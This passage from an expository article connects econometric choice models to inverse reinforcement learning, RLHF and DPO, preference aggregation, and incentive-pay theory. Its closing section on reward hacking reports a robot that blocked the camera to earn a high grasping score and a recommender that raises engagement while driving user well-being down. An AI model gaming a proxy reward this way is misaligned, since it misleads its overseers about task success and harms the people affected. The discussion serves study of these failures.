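Kang credits this theorem to Magnac and Thesmar for dynamic discrete choice (DDC) and to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) for the entropy model. *Gradients can train reward models* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) describes the 2021 result as a rediscovery.

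The match with the 1999 shaping theorem is close but not complete. The half that proves shaping harmless is the same, but the converse reaches the same set of rewards by a different argument. Ng and colleagues had to assume that the designer did not know the transition probabilities, because when these are known, a change such as raising the reward for hard running from 10 to 10.3 is also harmless. In the softmax model, that change would make the foreman run the machine gently on 60% of days instead of 66%. The frequencies depend on how much better one action is than another, so only a change that preserves all these differences leaves behaviour the same. Cao and colleagues note that, for a fixed environment, potentials describe all the equivalent rewards in the entropy model but not in the ordinary one.

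### A reward that repeats the old policy

If the potential Φ is the true value function V, the shaped reward is log π(a|s). In the workshop, this gives −0.41 for gentle running, −1.09 for hard running and 0 for repair. An observer can compute these numbers directly from the recorded frequencies, and they fit the foreman's behaviour perfectly.

If we ignore the future, these rewards make a working machine worth log(0.66 + 0.34) = 0, and a broken one is also worth 0. Including the future doesn't change these values, whatever the transition probabilities, because an average of zeros is zero. An agent that maximises this reward plus the entropy bonus therefore has no reason to prefer one next state to another, and it repeats the recorded policy in every state.

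If new parts stopped hard running from ever breaking the machine, the foreman would run it hard on 98% of days. If hard running always broke the machine, he would run it hard on fewer than 1% of days. An agent trained on the log-policy reward would run it hard on 34% of days in both cases.

The same reward fits under any discount factor, including zero. This illustrates another result of Magnac and Thesmar, restated in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025), that choice probabilities cannot separate the discount factor from the rewards without restrictions on preferences.

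### Anchor actions

Magnac and Thesmar's remedy is to assume that the reward of one action in each state is known. This anchor action supplies the n missing numbers. If a₀ is the anchor in state s, the equation for log π becomes

V(s) = r(s, a₀) − log π(a₀|s) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a₀) V(s′)

The equation is linear, and V is its only unknown. Once V is known, the equation for log π gives the reward of every other action.

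In the workshop, suppose the anchors are 6 for gentle running and −4 for repair. Then V(working) = 6 + 0.41 + 0.9 V(working), so a working machine is worth 64.1 and a broken one is worth −4 + 0.9 × 64.1 = 53.7. These values and the 34% frequency correctly imply that hard running earns 10.

Other restrictions can do the same job if there are enough of them and they are independent. With Rust's 90 mileage intervals, the records left 90 rewards free. The single replacement cost supplied 89 restrictions, and the zero operating cost at zero miles supplied the last. (Kang describes replacement as the anchor in this model, with a known cost, but Rust estimated that cost.)

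Analysts who lack information about the anchor often set its reward to zero. If gentle running and repair both earn 0, the same calculation gives −0.5 for hard running. The foreman actually earns 4 more by running the machine hard than by running it gently, so the comparison has the wrong sign. Setting both rewards to zero makes repair as attractive as gentle running, which removes most of the loss from a breakdown. With so little to lose, the foreman would usually avoid hard running only if it earned less than gentle running.

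The wrong anchor fits the old records as well as the right one, but its predictions are wrong when the machine changes. If the machine never breaks, it predicts hard running on 38% of days, while the true figure is 98%. If the machine always breaks, it predicts 30%, while the true figure is under 1%.

Kang calls an anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, whereas Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous". Kang is right that an anchor is compatible with any pattern of behaviour, but it excludes most of the rewards that could have produced the behaviour, possibly including the true one. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) provides a test. If a prediction changes with the normalisation, the data do not determine that prediction for at least some true parameter values.

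### Predictions that need no anchor

Some predictions are the same for every reward that fits the behaviour. If an insurer pays the workshop 2 for each repair, adding 2 to the repair reward raises hard running to 52% of days, whether the analyst starts from the true rewards, the log-policy rewards or the badly anchored ones. If the insurer instead pays half the cost of each repair, the subsidy is still 2, because a repair costs 4. But an analyst who had set the repair reward to zero would calculate a subsidy of zero and predict no change.

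Aguirregabiria proved in 2010 that predictions for fixed additions are safe in problems with two actions and a last period, and others extended the result to endless problems in 2014. Kalouptsidi and colleagues gave a general condition that covers almost any change to the model. An analyst can check it with the estimated transition probabilities. Its main consequences for behaviour are:

| Change | Do all fitting rewards give the same prediction? |
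|---|---|
| Rewards change by amounts fixed in advance | Yes |
| An action becomes unavailable | Yes, if the remaining states and transitions stay the same |
| Transition probabilities change | Generally not |
| Rewards change by a percentage | Only under restrictive conditions |
| One group receives another group's rewards | Only in special cases |

Rust predicted the demand for engines at different prices. If replacement costs may vary with mileage, this prediction counts as a percentage change and depends on the assumptions that identified the costs. Kalouptsidi and colleagues also found that assuming a functional form for the rewards can identify many predictions about changed transitions, provided the form is correct. Predicting welfare requires more assumptions than predicting behaviour.

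They showed how large the errors can be in a simulated market that firms enter and leave. An analyst rarely knows a firm's fixed costs, its entry cost and what it could sell its assets for on leaving, so they must assume a value for one of these. If they set fixed costs to zero, operating looks too profitable, and the model can match the observed entry and exit only by overestimating entry costs and resale values. A subsidy that pays a percentage of entry costs then looks larger than it is, and the model exaggerates how often firms enter and leave. If they set resale values to zero instead, estimated entry costs can be negative, and the predicted effect of the subsidy may have the wrong sign.

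A second application used real data on American farmland. An earlier study by Scott had set some costs of switching between crops and other uses to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added land resale prices, which they treated as direct measurements of the value function, and rejected the assumption that those costs were zero. Both versions of the model predicted the same long-run response of land use to crop returns. Their predictions for a higher replanting cost, which resembles a fertiliser tax, differed and could have opposite signs.

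Even fixed additions to the reward are unsafe when several decision makers respond to each other. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) explains that a subsidy to one firm changes that firm's behaviour, which affects its rival much like a change in transition probabilities would.

Machine-learning researchers have since found a use for the log-policy reward within these limits. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus prove that it gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transitions and discount factor stay the same. For a machine that starts in working order, always running it gently is worth 60 in true rewards, and always running it hard is worth 56.55. In log-policy rewards the values are −4.09 and −7.53, but the difference is still 3.45. The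 researchers also generalise the anchor from the reward of one action to the average reward of some reference policy in each state, which an analyst might get from a separate sample that includes rewards.

### Adversarial IRL

IRL researchers often want a robot to use an inferred reward in a new environment, which is the case that the log-policy reward handles worst. Fu, Luo and Levine proposed adversarial IRL for this purpose in 2018. It trains a policy alongside a classifier that tries to distinguish recorded transitions from those the policy generates. The policy learns to produce transitions that the classifier takes for recorded ones. The classifier compares the policy's own probability of an action with the exponential of a score of the form

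g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is meant to be the reward, and h is a potential that absorbs everything specific to the old environment. If training succeeds completely, the classifier can do no better than guess, and its score equals log π(a|s), the log-policy reward. An agent trained on the whole score would repeat the old policy, so whether g recovers the reward depends on whether the split between g and h is unique.

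Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward up to a constant if the reward depends only on the state, each action in a given state has only one possible outcome, and training reaches the exact solution. The transitions must also connect all the states through chains of pairs, where both states in a pair can follow the same state. The chains make the split unique. Suppose another potential, differing from the right one by Δ, also fits. Then γΔ(s′) − Δ(s) must depend only on s, because g does, so Δ must be equal for both states in each pair. Since the chains connect all the states, Δ is a constant.

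Kang shows that each condition is necessary for the argument. If g may depend on the action, any potential can move between g and h, and the full ambiguity returns. With random outcomes, h(s′) depends on which next state occurs but log π(a|s) does not, so the score may be unable to match log π(a|s). A 2024 variant removes this obstacle by replacing h(s′) with its average, but the argument still needs a condition on the transitions.

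Adversarial IRL has nevertheless worked in a demanding test. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues in which a simulated four-legged robot lost the use of two legs after training. A policy from an earlier adversarial method that only imitates behaviour failed completely. The reward from adversarial IRL let the robot learn a new crawling gait.

IRL researchers also adopted econometric anchors early. *Deep PQR* (2020), which cites Rust's bus study, recovers rewards by solving a Bellman equation for the anchor action and then running a regression.

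### Deadlines and second environments

Observing the same person under different circumstances can replace an assumption about the reward. A deadline is one source of such variation. Kim and colleagues studied this case in 2021 for problems with deterministic outcomes, and Cao and colleagues extended the result to problems with random outcomes.

Suppose the workshop will close on a known date, after which nothing has any value. On the last day, only that day's reward counts, so the foreman runs a working machine hard 98% of the time, which shows that hard running earns 4 more than gentle running. On the day before, he does so only 9% of the time, because a machine that broke would spend the last day in repair. The size of the drop implies that repair earns 10 less than gentle running. All three rewards are then known up to a common constant, which can't be determined from his choices.

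Identifying a reward from behaviour requires that the reward stay the same over time and that all states be reachable in some common number of steps. The second condition fails if a system always alternates between two groups of states. Adding c to every reward in one group and subtracting c/γ from every reward in the other, where γ is the discount factor, then changes no decision.

The other source of variation is a second environment. Cao and colleagues proved that two policies are enough to identify the reward, again up to a constant, if the decision makers share that reward and their transitions or discount factors differ sufficiently. Suppose the foreman also has a machine that never breaks, and runs it hard on 98% of days. The reward for hard running must then be 4 higher than for gentle running. On the ordinary machine, hard running is worth 0.68 less than gentle running overall, so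 the risk of a breakdown must lower its value by 4.68. Breakdowns happen half the time and the loss comes a day later, so a broken machine is worth 4.68/0.45 = 10.4 less than a working one. Of this, 0.4 is the average shock to gentle running, and the remaining 10 is the difference between the rewards for gentle running and repair.

*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition in terms of shaping. The method fails if shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second, not both trivial, produces the same new reward. No choice in either environment can then distinguish the new reward from the true one.

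Environments that barely differ satisfy the condition but give poor estimates. An error of 0.1 in the log-odds for the ordinary machine would shift the inferred repair reward by about 0.3 if the second machine never broke, but by about 3 if it broke 46% of the time. Cao and colleagues therefore recommend checking how much the equations magnify errors.

Rolland and colleagues extended the approach to more than two experts in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). According to Rawat and Rust, Rolland and colleagues proved that the inferred reward transfers if the environments' transition matrices are linearly independent, even if the reward is not fully identified. Yao and colleagues showed in 2024 that the behaviour of experts with different planning horizons identifies both the rewards and the discount factors.

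Of the IRL results, these go furthest beyond Magnac and Thesmar's theorem, which starts from one policy in one environment and uses an assumption about rewards to settle what that policy leaves undetermined. Econometricians have also used additional data, such as the resale prices of farmland, but those data measure values directly. The IRL theorems require only more behaviour, which a robotics researcher can often obtain by changing the environment. An economist usually cannot change the environment of someone like Zurcher, and has to find people who plausibly share the same preferences.

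### An exit option as an anchor

In 2026 Lee, Sudhir and Wang combined adversarial IRL with an econometric anchor to study readers of serialised fiction. Rawat and Rust explain that the reward for reading an episode depends on the action, so the original theorem does not apply. But a reader can always stop, and Lee and colleagues assumed that stopping gives no reward and leads to a final state with a potential of zero, which fixes the split between reward and potential.

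When exiting is worth zero, the Hotz–Miller inversion also gives values rather than only differences in value. If 80% of readers continue at some episode, continuing is worth log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, and the opportunity to choose is worth −log 0.2 = 1.61. If the next episode has the same figures and γ is 0.9, the reward for the current one is 1.39 − 0.9 × 1.61 = −0.06. These readers would continue almost entirely for what comes later.

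Lee and colleagues used neural networks to estimate rewards from the text of the chapters and then simulated different pricing rules. They found that charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving weaker ones free would keep people reading and raise revenue. As in any anchored model, the estimates depend on the value assigned to stopping, which here is zero. If some readers stop because they have found a better serial, stopping is worth more than that to them, and the model will attribute the difference to the episodes they left.

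Kang also identifies a limit on what the adversarial part contributes. When outcomes are certain, the trained classifier gives log π(a|s), as ordinary maximum likelihood does, and the anchor serves the same purpose as in Magnac and Thesmar's theorem. The classifier's score may differ from log π(a|s) when outcomes are random, and the anchor alone does not correct the difference.

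## Learning rewards from comparisons and discrete-choice theory

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires someone who can perform the task. Few people could steer a simulated robot through a backflip, but most can tell which of two attempts looks better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues built a reward from such judgements in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Contractors watched pairs of one- or two-second video clips and picked the clip in which better things happened. A neural network, called the reward model, learned to predict their choices, and a reinforcement-learning program then maximised the network's output. Teaching the backflip took about an hour of human time.

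Chatbot developers use the same method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes two answers to a prompt, a rater picks one, and the reward model learns from these picks to score answers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) counts this as inverse reinforcement learning because it infers a reward from human choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) disagrees because the aim is to train a new policy, not to explain observed behaviour. For an econometrician, the rater is making an ordinary choice without weighing future consequences, so the older theory of one-off choices applies.

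### Four sources of one formula

If the reward model gives answers A and B the rewards r(A) and r(B), it predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability

L(r(A) − r(B)), where L(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d))

If two options have equal rewards, the model gives each a 50% chance of being picked. If their rewards differ by 1, the option with the higher reward has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 4, it has a 98% chance. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded picks as probable as possible. For video clips, Christiano and colleagues added up the rewards of every step in the clip.

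In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that a person's impression of an item varies between judgements, with Gaussian noise around a fixed mean, and that the person chooses the item with the stronger impression. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave each item a positive strength and set its probability of being chosen to its strength divided by the sum of the two items' strengths. With exp r as the strength, this is the formula above. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce extended it to any number of options, starting from the axiom that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. McFadden showed in 1974 that people who maximise utility with Gumbel-distributed noise choose according to Luce's formula, so Thurstone's account and Bradley and Terry's formula differ only in the shape of the noise. At a reward difference of 1, Gaussian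 noise with the same variance gives the higher-reward item a 71% chance of being chosen, instead of 73%.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledged from the start that they had borrowed their formula from Bradley and Terry, Luce, and the psychologist Roger Shepard, and they compared their rewards to chess players' Elo ratings. They cited neither Thurstone nor McFadden, so they adopted the formula without economists' work on how it fails.

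They made one change of their own, assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is far better. Under this assumption, no clip can win more than 95% of its comparisons.

### From a reward to a policy and back

Once the reward model is ready, the developer trains the language model to score well on it. A penalty keeps the new policy π close to a reference policy π_ref, usually the language model before this training, because the reward model is unreliable for unfamiliar answers. For a given prompt, the policy maximises

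Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

The sums run over all possible answers y. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets the weight of this penalty.

To solve this, define a candidate policy

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

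r(y) = β log[π\*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z

Substituting this for r(y) turns the objective into β log Z minus β times the divergence of π from π\*. The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π = π\*, so π\* is the best policy. If the reference policy gives all answers the same probability, the penalty amounts to the entropy bonus of Ziebart and colleagues, and the softmax formula gives π\*.

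Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, credited this solution to earlier papers, the oldest from 2007. Their own step was to use the rearranged equation. Z is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too many to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt. It therefore cancels when a rater compares them:

P(A preferred to B) = L( β log[π(A)/π_ref(A)] − β log[π(B)/π_ref(B)] )

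In direct preference optimization (DPO), the developer adjusts the language model's own probabilities to make the recorded picks as likely as possible, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* illustrates the inversion with a small engine-replacement problem in which β = 0.5. At low mileage, keeping the engine earns 1 and replacing it earns −0.5. The reference policy keeps the engine 60% of the time, and the best penalised policy keeps it 96.8% of the time. Without the Z term, the inversion gives rewards of 0.24 for keeping the engine and −1.26 for replacing it. Both are 0.76 too low, but the difference between them, 1.5, is correct.

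### The same inversion in econometrics

The *Survey* traces a line from McFadden through Rust and maximum-entropy methods to DPO. The connection to the Hotz–Miller inversion takes one more line of algebra. With no future to consider, the value of an answer is simply its reward. The penalised policy is a softmax with scale β over r(y) + β log π_ref(y), so the inversion gives

β log π(A) − β log π(B) = [r(A) + β log π_ref(A)] − [r(B) + β log π_ref(B)]

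Moving the known reference terms to the left-hand side gives DPO's expression for the reward difference. DPO's 2023 inversion is therefore the logit case of Hotz and Miller's 1993 inversion, restricted to a single step. Rafailov and colleagues cited Bradley and Terry, Luce, and Robin Plackett, who had applied the formula to rankings. They did not cite McFadden, Rust, or Hotz and Miller.

The undetermined part of the reward also matches, since β log Z is one free number per prompt, just as choice probabilities leave one free number per state. Rafailov and colleagues proved that adding any function of the prompt to the reward changes neither the raters' predicted choices nor the best policy. Potential-based shaping reduces to adding such a function when there is no next state.

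In Hotz and Miller's use of the inversion, the probabilities and the decisions come from the same person, whereas in DPO the probabilities come from the model being trained and the decisions come from the raters. DPO's use was new, and in a test on summarising online posts, people preferred its summaries to those from the usual reinforcement-learning method in 58% of comparisons.

Econometricians had also developed methods that do not assume a logistic curve. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, points out that assuming the wrong curve can bias the inferred rewards. Kallus lets the curve L be any increasing function and estimates it together with the policy, adapting methods from Cosslett (1983) and Klein and Spady (1993). They aimed to recover the coefficients of a utility function, which requires strong assumptions. Kallus only needs the best policy for a fixed total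 divergence from the reference, and multiplying all the rewards by a positive number does not change that policy.

### Raters who want different things

In the summarisation test, two people who judged the same pair of summaries, one from each method, agreed only 65% of the time. A standard reward model treats all such disagreement as noise around one shared reward, but some raters may want different things.

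Suppose 70% of raters favour answer A with a utility difference of 1, and the other 30% favour B with a difference of 4. The first group picks A 73.1% of the time and the second 1.8% of the time. Across all raters, A wins with probability

0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 0.517

The pooled model therefore gives A a reward 0.07 higher than B's, but the mean utility difference is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, in favour of B. The logistic curve flattens out, so making a strong preference stronger barely changes how often people choose each option. Even if the minority's utility difference were 100, people would still choose A in 51.2% of comparisons.

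*The Sign Estimator* (2025) justifies mean utility as the target with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem assumes that each person and society as a whole obey the axioms of expected utility, that society treats people alike, and that it is indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone is. Under these assumptions, society must rank prospects by the sum of individual utilities. The theorem provides no way to put different people's utilities on one scale, so the example does this by assuming that everyone's shocks are the same size.

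Economists usually handle such differences with a mixed logit, which gives each person their own coefficients and averages the logit probabilities, as in the calculation above. According to *MixDPO* (2026), McFadden and Train proved in 2000 that a mixed logit can approximate any model of utility maximisation with random shocks, under mild conditions. An analyst with many choices from each rater could see that one group picks A 73% of the time and the other 2%, and recover the differences of 1 and −4. Pooled, anonymous picks do not allow this, because a population in which everyone preferred A by 0.07 would also pick A 51.7% of the time.

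*MixDPO* applies the idea to DPO by letting β, which it treats as the strength of preference, vary between comparisons. If β is always positive, the model can represent raters whose preferences differ in strength, but not raters who want opposite things.

Mixed logit also avoids a consequence of Luce's axiom, which economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose half of users always want a short answer and half a long one, and the developer adds a second short answer that differs only in wording. Each answer wins half its comparisons with each of the others, so three equal rewards fit the data perfectly. The logit then predicts that users offered all three will pick a short one two-thirds of the time. They will actually pick one half the time, because those who want a long answer still choose it. A developer who collects only pairwise comparisons would never see this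 error. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) explains that a logit cannot correctly predict choices from a new set when the utilities of different options are correlated, as they are for the two short answers.

### Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count when the choices depend on something missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats each of the other answers. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower.

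At the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. (Ziebart and colleagues' feature totals match for the same reason.) Because predicted wins rise with reward, the answer with more actual wins must have the higher reward. This assumes that raters see every pair equally often and that the model can give each answer any reward.

The 2023 theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues is partly an extension of earlier work. They noted that Rajkumar and Agarwal had related results in 2014, though those did not account for hidden differences between raters. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) also credits a 2009 paper by Anderson and colleagues.

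With only two answers, the Borda count follows the majority. With three it may not. Suppose 60% of raters rank A first, B second and C third, while 40% rank B first, C second and A third:

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks B first, although a majority prefers A to either rival. Without C in the data, it would rank A first. Borda count violates the economist Kenneth Arrow's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires a social ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. Luce's axiom has the same name but concerns odds instead of rankings.

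Raters can exploit this. If the 60% claim to prefer C to B, B's count falls to 40% and C's rises only to 50%, so A wins.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that an answer's Borda count is its average percentile among each rater's utilities. A large benefit to a few people therefore counts for little. In their example, mostly well-off students rate a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to leave them out. Mean utility would favour including them. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that favouring whoever has the most extreme preferences can also be dangerous. Borda count and mean utility rank answers the same way if the raters' deviations from the mean are independent and have the same, reasonably ordinary distribution for every answer.

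It has been proved that no method can always recover the ranking by mean utility from comparisons alone. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) therefore also uses each rater's response time. It applies the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence builds up at a rate set by the utility difference until the person decides. The choices alone still follow the Bradley-Terry formula. But in the standard version, a rater with a utility difference of 4 decides in about half the time of one with a difference of 1, so response times help indicate how strong a preference is.

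Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy was to estimate a distribution of utilities for each answer. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data preferred the harmful answer for 25% of prompts designed to elicit one, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness judgements. Scoring each answer by the bottom 1% of its estimated distribution reduced the rate to 20% or 13%, depending on how they represented the distribution. Accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

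The version that reached 20% gives each answer a mean and a variance. It predicts the winner by dividing the difference in means by the square root of the summed variances. Thurstone gave this formula in 1927 for items with independent noise of unequal variance.

### Rewards as a social choice

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proposed judging reward models by the axioms that social-choice theorists apply to voting rules. One axiom, Pareto optimality, requires A to rank above B if every rater prefers A. Another requires the rule to choose the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if one exists. The example in the table breaks the second axiom. Ge and colleagues showed that when reward models are linear in fixed features of the answers, Bradley and Terry's model and broad generalisations of it fail such basic axioms. This problem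 is also new to social choice, because a linear model cannot produce every ranking. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gives an algorithm that breaks the two axioms less often than the usual linear model.

Duplicates cause problems here too. If the data in the example contained five paraphrases of A, each would have a Borda count of 53%, compared with 50% for B, and A would again come first. *Enforcing Axioms* reports a 2025 result that reweighting the comparisons can make a reward model robust to such duplicates.

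Reweighting cannot help when majorities form a cycle. Suppose a third of raters rank the answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. All three Borda counts are 50%, so the fitted rewards are equal and the penalised policy stays at the reference policy. Because no single reward can represent such preferences, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites several alternatives. One is Nash learning from human feedback, which models the problem as a game between policies. Its solution is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In this cycle, without a penalty, that policy gives each answer a third of the time. Voting theorists already called such a mixture a maximal lottery.

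## Reward hacking and the theory of incentive pay

A reward model only estimates what raters want, and a program can earn a high score by exploiting the model's errors. Machine-learning researchers call this reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera, and the reward model wrongly gave it a high score. The reward used in training is a proxy for the one the designer has in mind.

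Organisations have the same trouble with people. *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, a 1975 article by the management scholar Steven Kerr, describes several cases, including universities that hope for good teaching but reward research. That same year the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The familiar version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, came from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. Neither Kerr nor Goodhart modelled how a worker responds to a bonus, so their articles can't be used to calculate how large a bonus should be. Economists built such models around 1990.

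### A bonus on a distorted measure

George Baker published one of these models in 1992. In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002), he described performance measures by two properties, distortion and risk.

Suppose an employee chooses how much to do of two activities, a = (a₁, a₂). The employer gains f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ but can measure only g·a = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂, and pays a bonus b per unit of g·a. The effort costs the employee |a|²/2 = (a₁² + a₂²)/2.

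The employee maximises b g·a − |a|²/2 and therefore chooses a = bg. The surplus, meaning the employer's gain minus the cost of effort, is then

b f·g − b²|g|²/2

and it is highest at b\* = f·g/|g|².

For example, a garage might pay mechanics for each completed repair. Repair work and honest diagnosis are each worth 1 per unit to the garage, so f = (1, 1). A unit of repair work adds 1 to the count of repairs, while a unit of honest diagnosis lowers it by 0.5 because some customers learn that they need no repair, so g = (1, −0.5). At pay rate b, the surplus is 0.5b − 0.625b², which is highest at b = 0.4 and negative above 0.8. At the best rate, the mechanic chooses a = (0.4, −0.2), where the −0.2 means that the mechanic talks customers into repairs they don't need.

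The garage's gain, 0.5b, keeps rising with the bonus, but the surplus falls because the cost of effort grows with the square of the bonus and part of the effort does harm. If nobody had to bear the cost of effort, the garage would have no reason to stop raising the bonus.

If the garage could measure its gain directly, g would equal f, and the best bonus and the surplus would both be 1. When the bonus is based on the count of repairs, the best surplus is 0.1. In general, the best bonus yields a fraction cos²θ of the possible surplus, where θ is the angle between f and g, here about 72°. The length of g doesn't affect the surplus, because doubling every score only halves the best bonus.

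The angle depends on the effects of the employee's actions, and past correlations can be a poor guide to it. A firm's share price and its long-run value may both rise and fall with the economy, even if the manager's decisions move them in different directions.

Risk lowers the best bonus further. If luck adds noise with variance σ² to the measure and the employee's risk aversion is ρ, the best bonus is f·g/(|g|² + ρσ²). In the garage example, ρσ² = 1.25 would halve it to 0.2. But distortion causes harm even without risk aversion, and *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) reviews "get what you pay for" problems among models that leave out risk aversion.

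### Tasks that compete for attention

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they have good measures of output. One of their examples was the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Unlike Baker's model, theirs lets work on one task make work on another harder, as it does when both draw on the same limited attention.

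Suppose an hour of teaching basic skills is worth 1 to a school and an hour of teaching creative thinking is worth 3, but the tests measure only basic skills. The teacher likes teaching creative thinking enough to do some of it without a bonus. If each extra hour of basic skills displaces half an hour of creative thinking, the school gains 1 but loses 1.5. A bonus for test scores then raises the scores but lowers what the pupils gain overall.

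Without risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's best bonus is the value of an hour spent on the measured task minus the value of the work it displaces, which is −0.5 here. A negative bonus pays teachers more when scores are lower, so if they can lower scores with no loss to themselves, the school does best to pay no bonus. If work on each task helped the other instead of displacing it, the best bonus would be higher than for basic skills alone.

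Their sharpest case is a builder who renovates a house. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail. The builder will work eight hours a day for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how the hours are split. Suppose the value of the job is the square root of the product of the hours spent on speed and the hours spent on detail. The homeowner asks for four of each, which gives a value of 4. If the homeowner then adds a bonus for speed, however small, an hour on speed pays more than an hour on detail, so the builder spends at least eight hours on speed and none on detail. The measured output at least doubles, but the value of the job falls to zero.

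Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is the best linear contract here, even if the builder does not mind risk. They assume that the unmeasured task is essential, that attention can move freely between tasks, and that the builder will work a normal day without a bonus and divide it as the homeowner asks. Prendergast (1999) reports the general prediction that jobs with much room for shifting effort will have no explicit pay for performance.

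An employee might also manipulate the measure itself. If manipulation wastes resources, the employer should weaken the bonus. With a suitable cost of manipulation, the best bonus is the same as in the model with noise.

### Attributes missing from the reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a related result for a robot that neither earns a wage nor dislikes work. A person's utility rises with each of several attributes of the world. The robot's reward depends on only some of these attributes and rises with each one it includes. Raising any attribute uses up limited resources.

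If the robot settles in a final state, every attribute omitted from its reward ends at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the robot could lower it further and spend the freed resources on attributes that the reward includes. The person may still end up better off than at the start. The main theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition for any incomplete reward to eventually push utility below any given level u, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is that, for every u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a bounded set.

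The proof of sufficiency uses the fact that some state in a bounded set of this kind has the highest reward. From that state, the robot can lower an omitted attribute slightly and raise an included one, which gives a higher reward than any state in the set. Once the robot's reward exceeds that maximum, utility must be below u.

Suppose a recommender system affects users' engagement e and their well-being w. Let 0 be the ordinary level of each, let e + w be at most 0, and let utility be −2⁻ᵉ − 2⁻ʷ, so that each further gain in either matters less. The system starts at e = −3 and w = 3, where utility is −8.1, and its reward counts only engagement. As the system increases engagement, utility rises to −2 at e = 0, then falls to −8.1 at e = 3 and −64 at e = 6. If well-being could not fall below −2, the system would stop at e = 2, where utility is −4.25, still better than at the start.

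With utility e + w, the total would stay at 0 however far the system went. The condition fails here because the set of states with e + w = 0 is unbounded. In Baker's garage, the gain is also linear in the activities, and it never falls as the bonus rises. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's loss comes from curvature, since each further unit of resources spent on an attribute adds less utility as the attribute grows. In the builder's case, the loss occurs instead because the neglected task is essential.

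### When is a proxy safe?

Skalse and colleagues asked which proxy rewards never rank a policy above one that is better under the true reward. They call two rewards hackable, relative to a set of policies, if they rank some pair of policies in the set in opposite orders. A tie under either reward does not count as opposite orders.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward for each is 1. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom never ranks a worse plan above a better one among the eight possible plans.

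If the robot can act at random, the second proxy can rank a worse policy above a better one. Always cleaning only the attic scores 1 on this proxy and has a true value of 1. Always cleaning the kitchen, and cleaning the attic nine times out of ten, scores only 0.9 on average but has a true value of 1.9.

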